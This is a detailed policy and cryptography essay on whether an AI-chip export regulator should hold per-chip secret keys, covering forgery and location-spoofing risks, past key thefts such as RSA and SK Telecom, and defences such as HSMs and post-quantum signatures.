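The United States may soon require companies to show that the AI chips they export have not ended up in forbidden countries. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years.

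None of the main proposals, including this bill, would have a regulator hold symmetric chip secrets, so a government database of them is hypothetical. But some of the proposals would need only small additions to create one.

### The proposals in late 2026

The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent abroad. The version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), lists on-site audits, declarations by a trusted company that controls the chips, and location checks in which a server at a known place times a chip's reply. Commerce could also choose another method that is equally effective. The department would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Rehman argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security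 Act* (2026) that the record should be compulsory because it would help with enforcement now and with checking compliance with treaties later.

Huizenga's text contains nothing about keys. Commerce could make companies supply "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms" for its record, and a very broad reading of those words might include keys. The text does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, so the checks would probably rely on keys that the chips already have. At least some of those are private keys that chips use to sign their reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that an Nvidia H100 has such a key, and that anyone who extracted it could make other chips pose as that H100.

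The industry disagrees about whether location checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

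Nvidia already has its own location-checking system, Fleet Intelligence. It covers more than 100,000 processors and uses data from servers and communication delays to check whether they are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November the company said it would make the system compulsory for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

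Commerce has also begun to control who uses chips abroad. Since 19 November, overseas data centres have needed an American licence to supply more than a set amount of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026). A chip's key would not help much in enforcing this rule, because it identifies the chip rather than the customer renting it.

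Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, come closest to describing the hypothetical database. They suggest that manufacturers give each chip a unique secret key and that landmark servers at known locations time the chips' replies. Separately, they suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, keep a central registry of serial numbers and owners. They do not specify whether the keys would be symmetric, and they do not propose that BIS hold them. But if the keys were symmetric, someone would need copies to check the replies, and the registry would be an obvious place to keep them.

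Landmark servers don't need copies of the secrets, because a landmark can record when a reply arrived and forward the reply to a central system for checking. A careless designer might still put copies on every one. Avellar and Grunewald already count the landmarks among the method's weak points, because someone who controls one can falsify its time measurements.

In the most detailed recent design with a regulator as the verifier, the regulator and the chips share no permanent secrets. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package and a small 5G cell at each approved data centre. The company running the cell would hold a permanent key for each chip, just as a mobile operator does for a SIM card. But the chip and the regulator would agree on a separate key for the location checks, using the quantum-resistant method ML-KEM and signing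 their messages. A thief with the mobile company's keys could not forge the chip's replies to the regulator. A thief who broke into the regulator's systems could steal the keys for current sessions, but these would be useless once the chips had agreed on new ones. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated the checks with an older key exchange and no signatures, so they have not tested this part of the design.

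### What the database would hold

A regulator that did choose permanent symmetric keys would need at least four pieces of information about each chip.

| Field | Purpose | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier | Finding the right record | 16 bytes |
| Chip secret | Checking the chip's answers | 32 bytes |
| Registered owner | Knowing whom to ask about a failed check | 8 bytes |
| Registered site | Knowing where the chip should be | 8 bytes |

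The last two can be short reference numbers that point to separate lists of companies and addresses. Each record then takes up 64 bytes, and the records for ten million chips take up 640 megabytes. The keys alone take up 320 megabytes, which a thief could send over a 100-megabit connection in 26 seconds. The keys of all 100,000 processors now in Fleet Intelligence would take up 3.2 megabytes, about the size of one phone photo.

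Even if the database held no keys, a hostile state that stole it would learn where much of the world's AI computing is and who owns it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, warned about this kind of exposure because the same chips are in sensitive government and military systems. The danger would remain if the regulator used signatures, because it comes from the registry of locations and owners.

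The keys would be most useful to the chips' owners. An owner already knows a chip's identifier, where the regulator believes it is, and when a challenge arrives. A dishonest owner therefore needs only the key, unlike a thief with SecurID seeds or SIM keys.

### Forging, cloning and sending commands

Suppose a chip answers a challenge r with a report on its firmware and a tag, MAC(k, r, report). Anyone with the key k can write a different report and compute a valid tag for it. An owner with k could run forbidden firmware on the chip and use another computer to send the regulator reports that the approved version was still in place. If the chip also encrypted its reports with k, the thief could read old ones.

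A thief could also move identities between chips. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers may remove a serial number from one chip and attach it to another. This would fool someone reading labels, but the second chip would fail an electronic check because it has the wrong key. With the stolen key, a computer next to the substitute chip could answer the check as if it were the registered chip. The best identities to steal would be those of chips that are broken or in storage, because the real chip would never answer at the same time.

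A thief could also use the keys against honest owners. If chips send reports without waiting for a challenge, the thief could send a false report in a competitor's name saying that its chip runs forbidden firmware. If chips report only when challenged, the thief would have to intercept the regulator's challenges to do this.

Theft would be more dangerous if the regulator used the same keys to control the chips. According to Reuters, Foster planned a bill in 2025 that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a proposal for chips that depend on a signal, which the authorities could switch off if somebody diverted a batch. Rajaraman and colleagues propose short leases, under which a chip could run for a limited time after each successful location check and would stop when its lease ran out.

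If the chip used k to recognise such commands, a thief could compute the tag for "run for another year" and keep a smuggled chip working. The thief could also compute the tag for "stop" and, with a way to deliver the command, disable other people's chips. With the whole database, a hostile state might be able to halt chips in many data centres at once. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy feared that attackers could disable chips through the checking mechanism, and a stolen command key would be one way to do so. Huizenga's text reduces this risk by not directing Commerce to require kill switches.

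Stealing chip secrets would not have this effect if the regulator signed its commands. In the 5G CATS design, the regulator signs each lease with its own private key, so a thief with only the chips' keys could not issue one. The regulator would still have to protect the signing key, because a thief who stole it could grant leases to every chip. But it is only one key, and the regulator would not need a copy of anything inside the chips.

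### A thousand missing chips

Suppose a company has a licence for 1,000 chips at a data centre 50 kilometres from a landmark server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so each kilometre adds a hundredth of a millisecond to the round trip. The round trip over 50 kilometres takes half a millisecond, and the equipment at both ends adds another half. The regulator accepts any correct answer that arrives within 2 milliseconds, and no answer can arrive that quickly from more than 200 kilometres away.

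The company secretly sells the chips to a buyer 3,000 kilometres from the data centre. It has three ways to answer the regulator's challenges.

1. The chips answer from their new location. The round trip takes around 30 milliseconds, so they fail.
2. A computer at the data centre forwards each challenge to the chips and returns their answers. This adds 30 milliseconds to the usual time, so the chips fail again.
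3. The company obtains the 1,000 stolen keys, which fill 32 kilobytes, and loads them onto a computer at the data centre. The computer calculates each answer itself in a few millionths of a second. The answers arrive after about one millisecond, and all 1,000 chips pass.

The timing check measures the distance to the machine that computed the answer. If only the chip and the regulator have the key, that machine must be the chip. Once somebody else has the key, the answer proves only that a machine with a copy of the key is near the landmark.

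More precise timing would not help. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate how far away a relayed chip could be without failing the check as

d = c × (T − T_min) / 2,

where c is the speed of light in fibre, T is the longest round trip that the regulator accepts, and T_min is the shortest one that it has seen from an honest chip. In their simulations of a fast 5G service, T − T_min was 2.60 milliseconds, so d is 260 kilometres. The system rejected every answer relayed from 300 kilometres away. These are good results against forwarding, but a computer with the stolen keys doesn't forward anything, so the real chips can be at any distance.

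One ordinary computer could imitate all 1,000 chips. If the regulator challenged each chip every minute, the computer would have to calculate about 17 tags a second, and a laptop can calculate hundreds of thousands. The computer could also add small random delays and fail an occasional check, as a real chip would.

An inspector who visited the data centre could still discover that the chips had gone, but smugglers have allegedly tried to deceive inspectors before. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly filled a site with non-working copies of servers, complete with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment already in China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection.

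Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works, and mention a cryptographic check of a running chip as a stronger way to confirm a serial number. Smugglers with stolen keys could defeat that check too by hiding a small computer in each dummy server. Inspectors would then need a test that doesn't rely on the key, such as opening the server or giving it a large calculation that only a real AI chip could finish in time.

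Another test that doesn't rely on the key is to ask for the chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to somewhere like an American embassy. If a site should have 10,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing, each request has a 10% chance of naming a missing one. The chance that at least one of n requests does so is

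1 − 0.9^n,

which reaches 90% after 22 requests. But if BIS did not suspect any particular site and picked from all ten million chips in the registry, it would need about 23,000 requests for the same chance. Remote checks are supposed to tell inspectors where to look, and stolen keys would make the emptied site look normal.

### Who would steal the keys, and who would notice

The most likely thief is a state whose companies cannot legally buy the best chips. China is the obvious example, since current American controls are largely meant to keep advanced chips out of it. Chinese intelligence services could steal the database once and give small groups of keys to trusted smugglers. A smuggling network might also bribe an employee of the regulator. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, 1,000 chips are worth $30 million, which would pay for a large bribe.

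AI may also soon give thieves much more help. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the British institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

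A smuggler would not report the misuse of a chip's key, whereas the holders of tokens and SIM cards had every reason to complain.

| | SecurID seeds | SIM keys | Chip secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely thief | A state or criminals who want to enter a company's network | An intelligence agency | A state that cannot buy the chips, or smugglers |
| Interest of the device's holder | Stopping the misuse | Stopping the misuse | Hiding the misuse, if the holder is the smuggler |
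| What the verifier sees | An ordinary login | Nothing during eavesdropping; an ordinary connection from a clone | An ordinary successful check |
| Who might notice | The company's security staff | A customer whose card somebody has cloned | An inspector, or an investigator following shipments |

Someone who logs in with a stolen seed may later do something suspicious, as may have happened at Lockheed Martin. But a computer that answers for missing chips does nothing unusual from the regulator's point of view, because it only sends the same short answers as the chips did, from the same building.

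Investigators could still find the chips by other means, but slowly. Rajaraman and colleagues describe several recent smuggling cases in which investigators used shipping and payment records to work out the route months or years later. In one, prosecutors allege that the owner of a California server business sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Location checks should shorten that delay, but smugglers who used stolen keys to fake the answers could lengthen it by giving investigators a reason to look elsewhere.

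### What a suspected theft does to the evidence

The regulator's checks would lose some of their value as soon as it had reason to suspect a theft, even if nobody had taken anything. Suppose inspectors think there is a 5% chance that a chip is missing from a site. If the keys are safe, a chip that is there passes 99.9% of its checks and a missing one passes 1%, so one successful check reduces the chance that the chip is missing from 5% to about 0.05%.

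Now suppose the regulator discovers signs of an intruder and thinks there is a one in five chance that a dishonest owner would have the stolen key. An owner with the key can pass every time, so the chance that a missing chip appears to pass becomes

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208.

A successful check now reduces the chance that the chip is missing from 5% to only about 1.1%, which is 20 times as high as it would be if the keys were safe. As long as the owner may have the key, that chance stays at about 1% however many checks succeed. With safe keys and independent checks, ten successes in a row would make it practically certain that the chip is there.

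The doubt would also cover checks made before the discovery. If intruders had been inside for more than three years, as they were at SK Telecom, the regulator could not rely on any answer from that time. It couldn't clear up the doubt quickly, because re-keying the chips would be slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) warns that if chips' security features turn out to be flawed, the remedy could be to replace millions of expensive chips. Stolen keys could require the same remedy if the chips had no way to accept new ones.

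The theft would also make a failed check weaker evidence. An owner whose chip reported forbidden firmware could already accuse the regulator of producing the tag itself, and could now blame the thief too. If the checks supported a treaty, a state that had stolen the database could cast doubt on the other ten million keys by publishing ten of them.

### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the American government planned a similar database for the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own 80-bit key, and two government agencies were to hold copies so that police with legal authorisation could listen to a call.

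The designers split each key, K, into two random-looking parts of the same length:

K = K1 ⊕ K2.

NIST was to hold one part of K and an office of the Treasury Department the other. Neither part alone revealed anything about K, so a thief would have had to steal from both agencies. Before each call, the chip sent its serial number and the temporary key for that call, encrypted with K. The police could use the serial number to request the right two parts, combine them into K and decrypt the temporary key. A thief with K could have decrypted recorded calls, much as someone with a stolen SIM key could.

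Splitting each key in two suited Clipper because the agencies expected to combine the parts only for the small number of phones under investigation. A chip regulator, however, would need every key regularly. If it combined the parts on one machine for each check, that machine would handle all the keys, and an intruder who controlled it could collect them.

Clipper also had a flaw unrelated to its database. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a checksum protecting the message for the police was only 16 bits long. A user could try random messages until one passed the check, which took about 65,000 attempts on average, and then make encrypted calls that the police could not open. Few people outside the government bought Clipper devices, and the government gave up the plan within a few years. There is no sign that anyone stole the keys, but the scheme was too small and short-lived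 for this to be good evidence that the database was safe.

### Intel's provisioning keys

Intel's store of keys for SGX is a closer precedent. SGX is a feature of some Intel processors that runs programs in a protected area of memory and lets a processor prove to a distant computer which program is running there. In a special facility, Intel generates a random secret for each processor, called the root provisioning key. It burns the key into fuses in the chip and keeps a copy.

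In the original system, a processor used a key derived from this secret to prove to Intel's server that it was genuine. The server then helped it obtain a separate key that it used to sign its reports. Someone who stole Intel's copies of these secrets could have written software to impersonate genuine processors, obtain signing keys and sign false reports.

In a later version, some processors calculate a signing key directly from the secret in their fuses. Intel uses its own copy of the secret to calculate and certify the matching public key. Anyone checking a report needs only the public key, but a thief with Intel's copies of the secrets could calculate the private keys. Signatures therefore do not remove the danger if the manufacturer keeps the secret used to derive the signing key.

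No theft of Intel's copies has become public since SGX processors went on sale in 2015. Researchers have instead attacked the processors. In 2018 a team used a flaw called Foreshadow to extract the signing key from a machine they controlled. Intel's record suggests that a company can protect a very large store of chip secrets for years. But Intel needs its copies mainly when it sets up or recertifies a processor, so it can keep the original secrets in an isolated facility. A regulator that used chip secrets for every location check would need them far more often.

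### The case for keeping the database

A regulator would still have several advantages over RSA and the mobile operators. It would have fewer keys to protect, ten million in this example, whereas Gemalto made roughly two billion SIM cards each year. The chips would also be in known buildings and belong to companies that could lose their licences, while SIM cards are carried by people who may never respond to an offer of a replacement.

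The checks would not be urgent either. An operator has to authenticate a phone within moments, at any hour, and its subscriber servers must communicate with many other systems to do so. A regulator could check each chip once a day, which for ten million chips is about 116 checks a second. A small, closed system used only for this could handle that load.

The best argument for the database is that a regulator can send inspectors. A thief can exploit a stolen SecurID seed or SIM key without visiting the victim, but a smuggler with stolen chip secrets still has to remove chips from a building the regulator knows about and keep inspectors from noticing they are gone. If ten million chips were spread over 1,000 sites, visiting each site once a year would take about 19 visits a week. At a site with a tenth of its chips missing, an inspector who tested 22 at random would have a 90% chance of finding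 at least one missing. A smuggler who expected such a visit every year might decide that the secrets weren't worth the trouble.

This argument works only if inspections are frequent and thorough. Avellar and Grunewald say BIS is short of money and relies on outdated technology, and they consider on-site inspections too expensive for routine use. The Chip Security Act does not require inspections. Rehman points out that Commerce could choose another method, and that the bill's "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner might have time to move or replace equipment before the inspectors arrived.

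Remote checks are most useful in places where inspectors seldom go or have no right to enter. Correct answers from a chip may be the regulator's only regular evidence there, and a smuggler with the chip's stolen key could keep sending correct answers for years.

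## Designs that shrink or remove the database

A regulator could make its database of chip secrets harder to steal, keep less in it, or eliminate it by using signatures. The earlier thefts are a good test of each design because the thieves took keys from three different places: RSA's archive, files on their way from SIM card makers to operators, and SK Telecom's live servers.

### Hardware security modules

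A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant computer that uses keys without releasing them. It needs to hold only one storage key, W, because an ordinary database can hold all ten million chip secrets encrypted with W. For each check, the server sends the HSM the encrypted secret and the chip's answer. The HSM decrypts the secret internally and uses it to check the answer.

A thief who copied this database would get only encrypted records, so an HSM would have protected the keys that SK Telecom stored in plain text. 3GPP's *Study on storage and transport of 5G Core (5GC) security parameters* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in the 5G standards, in which a database holds each SIM key in encrypted form and a separate part of the network holds what is needed to decrypt it. But the study notes that the standards do not define how operators should secure this storage, so an operator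 could put both parts within reach of the same intruder. SK Telecom's *SKT 정보보호백서 2025* (2025), a white paper with figures from June 2026, lists all four of the company's tasks for encrypting SIM keys as complete. The list does not show where the company keeps the decryption key.

An intruder who controls the server can still send requests to the HSM. If the HSM returns MAC(k, r) for any challenge r, the intruder can use the HSM to answer for missing chips. A safer HSM would choose r itself and reply only "correct" or "incorrect", so the intruder never obtains a valid tag. It should also sign its replies, or the intruder could change "incorrect" to "correct" in the regulator's records.

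A mobile operator can't restrict its HSM this much, because the network needs the encryption keys for each connection. But if the HSM chooses RAND itself, an intruder can't submit the RAND from an old recording to get the key that decrypts that recording.

HSMs can protect keys at the factory and in transit too. If the factory's HSM encrypts each key for the regulator's HSM, the key is never readable between them. GCHQ could not have read files encrypted this way, and RSA's intruders could not have copied usable seeds from an archive of them. 3GPP warns that spare SIM keys stored at a factory without a certified HSM-based system may leak over time.

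The regulator can afford an HSM, which costs roughly as much as an AI chip, but backing up W is harder. If the only HSM fails, the regulator loses W and with it every chip secret. It therefore needs a second copy of W, which it could split among several custodians so that none can restore it alone.

### Offline storage

A maker that rarely needs its archive can disconnect it from every network. *Good Enough Security* argued that the only real defence against a determined attacker is to keep nothing they badly want on a network connected to the internet. To do this, RSA would have had to pay for a separate network and accept slower customer support.

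Offline storage would probably have prevented the RSA theft. It would not have protected the files that GCHQ intercepted, since those had already left the factory, or SK Telecom's keys, which the company needed all day. A regulator could keep its chip secrets offline only if it prepared its checks in advance.

### A limited stock of challenges and answers

Mobile operators already prepare checks in advance by sending foreign networks sets of challenges and answers instead of Ki. According to 3GPP, a 3G home operator can compute these sets ahead of time and send them in an ordered batch. A thief who breaks into the foreign network gets the unused sets but not Ki.

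A regulator could use the same method:

1. A machine with no network connection holds the chip secrets. Once a week, it picks seven random challenges for each chip and computes the answers.
2. Staff carry the challenges and answers to an online server.
3. The server uses one challenge per chip each day and then deletes it.

A week's stock of challenges and answers for ten million chips takes up about 3.4 gigabytes, at 16 bytes per challenge and 32 per answer. That is larger than the database of secrets, but a thief who copies it can answer for the chips for only a week. The regulator can recover by destroying the stock and bringing in a new one, without re-keying any chips. However, an undetected intruder can copy each new batch as it arrives, and the intruders at SK Telecom stayed for more than three years.

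The server must never use a challenge twice, as in any challenge-response system. 3GPP's *25.5.5 Process Obtain_Authent_Sets_SGSN* lets operators reuse old authentication sets in 2G but forbids reuse in 3G.

5G AKA, one of 5G's authentication methods, no longer lets foreign networks fetch sets of challenges and expected answers ahead of time. It also gives them only a hash of the expected answer, as 3GPP specifies. The foreign network hashes the phone's answer and checks that the hashes match. A regulator's online server could likewise store hashes instead of answers. A thief could not then use the stolen hashes to answer for a chip that is broken or lost.

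Hashing would not protect the location check, though. A smuggler who has stolen next week's challenges can give them to the real chip, wherever it is, and load its answers onto a computer at the registered site so that the computer replies on time.

### One master key or ten million random ones

A key derivation function (KDF) turns a secret and a label into a new key. With a single master key, M, a regulator could give each chip the key

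k_i = KDF(M, id_i),

where id_i is the chip's identifier. It would not need to store any chip secrets, because it could recompute each one from M.

This design would also remove the need to send files of keys, because the factory and the regulator would have to share only M, which someone could carry by hand. 3GPP notes that operators typically give card makers their constant OP by non-electronic means. If card makers had derived SIM keys from a master key delivered this way, GCHQ would have found no key files to intercept.

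But M is only 32 bytes long, and because the identifiers are not secret, whoever steals M can calculate the key of every chip, including chips that the factory has not made yet. If the chips have independent random keys encrypted with W, a thief needs both W and the database.

With a well-designed KDF, even thousands of stolen chip secrets would not help a thief find M or any other chip's key. GCHQ's "Ki generation" suggests that some SIM makers used a weaker rule.

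A maker could limit the damage from a theft by using a new master key for every 10,000 chips and destroying its copy when the batch is finished. A thief at the factory would then get the key to one batch at most. But a regulator with ten million chips would need all 1,000 batch keys, and a thief who broke into its systems could take them all at once.

Storage is so cheap that saving a few hundred megabytes does not justify the risk of a single master key. Easier delivery is a better argument for a master key, but encrypting random keys for the regulator's HSM protects them in transit almost as well. A regulator that did use a master key should never let it leave an HSM.

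### Removing the maker's copy

The maker can delete its copies of the keys after delivery. 3GPP describes SIM card factories as storing keys for an agreed period. If RSA had sold tokens at a steady rate, each lasting five years, and had deleted every seed after 30 days, the thieves would have found about 1.6% of the seeds in use, or about 660,000 out of 40 million. But RSA's customers would have had to keep their own backups.

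Customers can also generate the seeds and load them into the tokens themselves, if the hardware allows it. The maker then never has a copy to lose or send. This would have prevented both the theft from RSA and GCHQ's interception, but every customer would have needed extra equipment and had more work to do. It would not have helped SK Telecom, because the intruders there took the verifier's copies.

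A regulator could not let the owners of AI chips load the keys, because a dishonest owner could pass them to a smuggler. The regulator would have to send staff or a trusted machine to the factory instead.

### Keys that advance by hashing

The chip and the regulator could replace their shared key every day by hashing it:

k_(t+1) = H(k_t).

H is a one-way function, so anyone can calculate it but nobody can feasibly reverse it. The regulator deletes each old key after calculating the new one.

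Suppose a thief copies k_100 on day 100. The thief can calculate k_101 = H(k_100), k_102 = H(k_101) and so on, and use these keys to forge the chip's later reports. To read or forge a report from day 99, the thief would need k_99, which means finding a value whose hash is k_100. With 256-bit keys, that is infeasible even for a quantum computer, so past reports are safe. Forward secrecy could give mobile networks similar protection for past calls.

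The method would help a regulator defend its older evidence after a theft. But the protection ends on the day the thief first copies a key, even if the regulator discovers the theft later. The regulator also cannot recheck old tags after deleting the keys, so it must check each report on arrival and keep a reliable record of the result.

The chip can do this without rewritable memory by keeping the original key, k_0, in fuses and hashing it once for each key change. After ten years of daily changes, that takes only 3,650 hashes. But nobody else may keep k_0, because anyone who obtained a copy from the maker's archive or an intercepted file could calculate every later key. Even with this design, SK Telecom would have had to replace its SIM cards, since the thieves could have calculated all the future keys from the stolen ones.

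### Physically unclonable functions

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on tiny, uncontrollable differences between chips. In one design, the factory gives each chip many challenges and records the responses in a table. The verifier later repeats a challenge and checks the chip's response against the table. The chip stores no key, but the table must be kept as secret as a key database, because anyone who copies it can answer the same challenges.

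A PUF can also reproduce the same key whenever the chip needs it. LG U+'s *LG유플러스-ICTK, 고객이 안심하는 양자보안 만든다* (2025) announced plans to use a PUF in the operator's key management server, so that the server could regenerate its keys instead of storing them. This design protects the keys from someone who steals the server's storage, but not necessarily from an intruder who can make the running server use them. A PUF in a chip makes the chip's key harder to extract but doesn't protect the verifier's copy.

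| Design | Theft from the maker, as at RSA | Interception, as by GCHQ | Theft from live servers, as at SK Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSMs | Stops copying if the maker uses one | Stops it if the sender encrypts keys for the receiver's HSM | Stops copying, but an intruder may still misuse the HSM |
| Offline archive at the maker | Probably stops it | No help | No help |
| Stock of precomputed answers | No help unless the main store is offline | No help | Limits the loss to the current stock |
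| Master key | Makes it worse unless M stays in an HSM | Stops it if M travels by hand | Makes it worse unless M stays in an HSM |
| Prompt deletion by the maker | Limits the loss to recent deliveries | No help | No help |
| Seeds loaded by the customer | Stops it | Stops it | No help |
| Keys that advance by hashing | No help if the maker keeps k_0 | No help if the file contains k_0 | Protects past reports only |
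| PUF with a table of responses | No help | No help | No help |

### Signing with hashes

With signatures, the verifier needs only public keys, so a thief who copies its files cannot impersonate any chip. NIST has approved several signature methods that should resist quantum computers. Two of them, LMS and SLH-DSA, rely only on hash functions.

The basic idea uses the same one-way steps as the advancing key. Suppose a chip wants to sign one number, m, from 0 to 3. It picks two random secrets, s and u, and publishes H³(s) and H³(u), where H³ means hashing three times. To sign m, it reveals

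H^m(s) and H^(3−m)(u).

For m = 2, the chip reveals H²(s) and H(u). The verifier hashes H²(s) once and H(u) twice, then checks that the results match the published values.

A forger could hash H²(s) once to get H³(s), which is half of a signature on 3. But the other half is u, which the forger cannot recover from H(u). To sign 0 or 1, the forger would have to work back from H²(s) to s or H(s). The second chain of hashes runs in the opposite direction so that any change to m requires reversing one of the two chains.

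The chip can use these secrets only once. If it signed both 0 and 3, it would reveal s and u, and anyone could then sign any number.

To sign a whole message, LMS first hashes it to 256 bits. In one common version, it then splits the hash into 32 numbers from 0 to 255 and signs each with its own chain, using two more chains to prevent changes to the numbers. LMS combines up to millions of one-time public keys into a single public key by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one value remains. Each signature includes the hashes needed to compute that final value from its one-time public key.

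An LMS signer must keep track of which one-time keys it has used. If a fault or a restored backup causes it to reuse one, someone may be able to forge signatures. A chip that signed a report every minute would use up a million one-time keys in two years. LMS therefore suits a manufacturer that signs new firmware a few times a year better than a chip that answers regular checks.

SLH-DSA doesn't need to keep count, because it chooses from so many keys that harmful reuse is extremely unlikely. However, its signatures are larger and slower to produce. The small 128-bit version takes about 2 million hash calculations to sign and about 2,000 to verify. A chip that computes a million hashes a second would need about two seconds to sign and two milliseconds to verify.

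### Signing with lattices

ML-DSA is faster and suits regular checks better. The chip has a public matrix A and two secret lists of small numbers, s and e. It publishes A and

t = A·s + e,

with all arithmetic done modulo a fixed prime. Recovering s from A and t is a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve it, even with a quantum computer. Leaving out some details, the chip signs a message as follows.

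1. It picks a random list y, computes A·y and rounds the result.
2. It hashes the message together with the rounded result to get a number, c.
3. It computes z = y + c·s. If z is so large that it could reveal something about s, the chip starts again with a new y.
4. It sends c and z as the signature.

The verifier computes A·z − c·t, which equals A·y − c·e. Because c·e is small, this rounds to the same value as A·y, and hashing that rounded value with the message gives c again.

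| Method | Public key | Signature or tag |
|---|---|---|
| MAC with a 256-bit hash | None | 32 bytes |
| Elliptic curve signature (not safe from quantum computers) | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| LMS, about a million signatures | 56 bytes | 1,772 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44, the smallest version | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87, the largest version | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| SLH-DSA, small 128-bit version | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes |
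| SLH-DSA, small 256-bit version | 64 bytes | 29,792 bytes |

An ML-DSA-87 signature is about 145 times as long as a MAC tag, but the load would still be small for a data centre. If ten million chips each sent one signature a day, the regulator would receive about 46 gigabytes a day, or an average of 4.3 megabits a second. An ordinary processor core can verify a signature in roughly a tenth of a millisecond, so it could check a day's signatures in under 20 minutes. The regulator could store a 32-byte hash of each public key and have the chip send the full key. Its list would then be no larger than the database of secrets it replaced.

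### Checking location with a slow signature

Signing speed matters more when the regulator uses response time to measure distance. A fast processor can produce an ML-DSA-87 signature in a fraction of a millisecond, but a small security processor may take much longer. The time also varies because the chip repeats part of the calculation until it gets an acceptable z, which takes about four attempts on average. In a location check, each tenth of a millisecond of uncertainty corresponds to about 10 kilometres of fibre.

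The regulator can avoid this problem by not timing the signature:

1. The chip picks a random number n and keeps it secret.
2. The landmark server sends a random challenge, r.
3. The chip immediately returns n, and the landmark stops its clock.
4. The chip signs r and n together and sends the signature when it is ready.

If a smuggler has moved the chip 3,000 kilometres away, a computer at the registered site cannot return n in time, because the chip has not released it yet. The smuggler could get n early by sending the chip a false challenge, but the chip would then sign that challenge instead of r. The chip must use each n only once. Stealing the regulator's list would not help the smuggler, because the list contains nothing that can produce the chip's signature.

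### Support in chips

By late 2026, chips that could verify quantum-resistant signatures were on sale, but support for producing the signatures was less mature. A chip only has to verify its maker's signature to check its firmware at start-up, but it must sign its own attestations.

OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the chip was in Chromebooks on sale to the public and could verify firmware with SLH-DSA. *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan* explains that the verification code is in the chip's permanent memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. Google planned to put the chip into its data centres later that year and had begun work on a second generation that would use lattice methods such as ML-DSA for both start-up checks and attestation.

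Caliptra is a similar open-source design for data centre processors, including the graphics processors used for AI. The specification from the CHIPS Alliance, an industry group, requires each chip to sign attestations with keys derived from a secret unique to that chip. Slides from the CHIPS Alliance (2025) list ML-DSA and a quantum-resistant form of device identity among the features of version 2.0. The group released version 2.1 in October 2025, and ABI Research, a consultancy, reports that it includes a dedicated circuit for ML-DSA-87. Manufacturers still have to build the design into their processors, and they cannot add it to those already sold.

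Separate security chips are another option. Microchip (2026) expanded its range of quantum-ready controllers in April, partly for data centres. A controller on a server's circuit board can prove its own identity, but a smuggler might remove the AI chips and leave the controller behind. A regulator would therefore prefer a key inside the AI chip.

The main technical risk is that an owner extracts the private key by measuring the chip's power use or radio emissions while it signs. lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains OpenTitan, says quantum-resistant methods are more complex than ciphers and hash functions and have less mature implementations. Designers can hide the key by mixing it with random numbers during the calculation, but this slows the chip. In December 2025 the OpenTitan project approved extra circuits that should keep the slowdown below 30%, according to lowRISC.

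Storage is less of a problem. A chip using ML-DSA-87 needs to store only a 32-byte starting value, from which it can recompute the full 4,896-byte private key, according to draft IETF guidance for small devices. That value fits into 256 fuses, as many as a 256-bit symmetric key needs.

### What stays secret

The chip still has to protect its private key. An owner who extracts the key can impersonate only that chip, provided the chip generated the key itself. If factory equipment generates the key, or the secret it is derived from, the maker may keep a copy, as Intel does for SGX.

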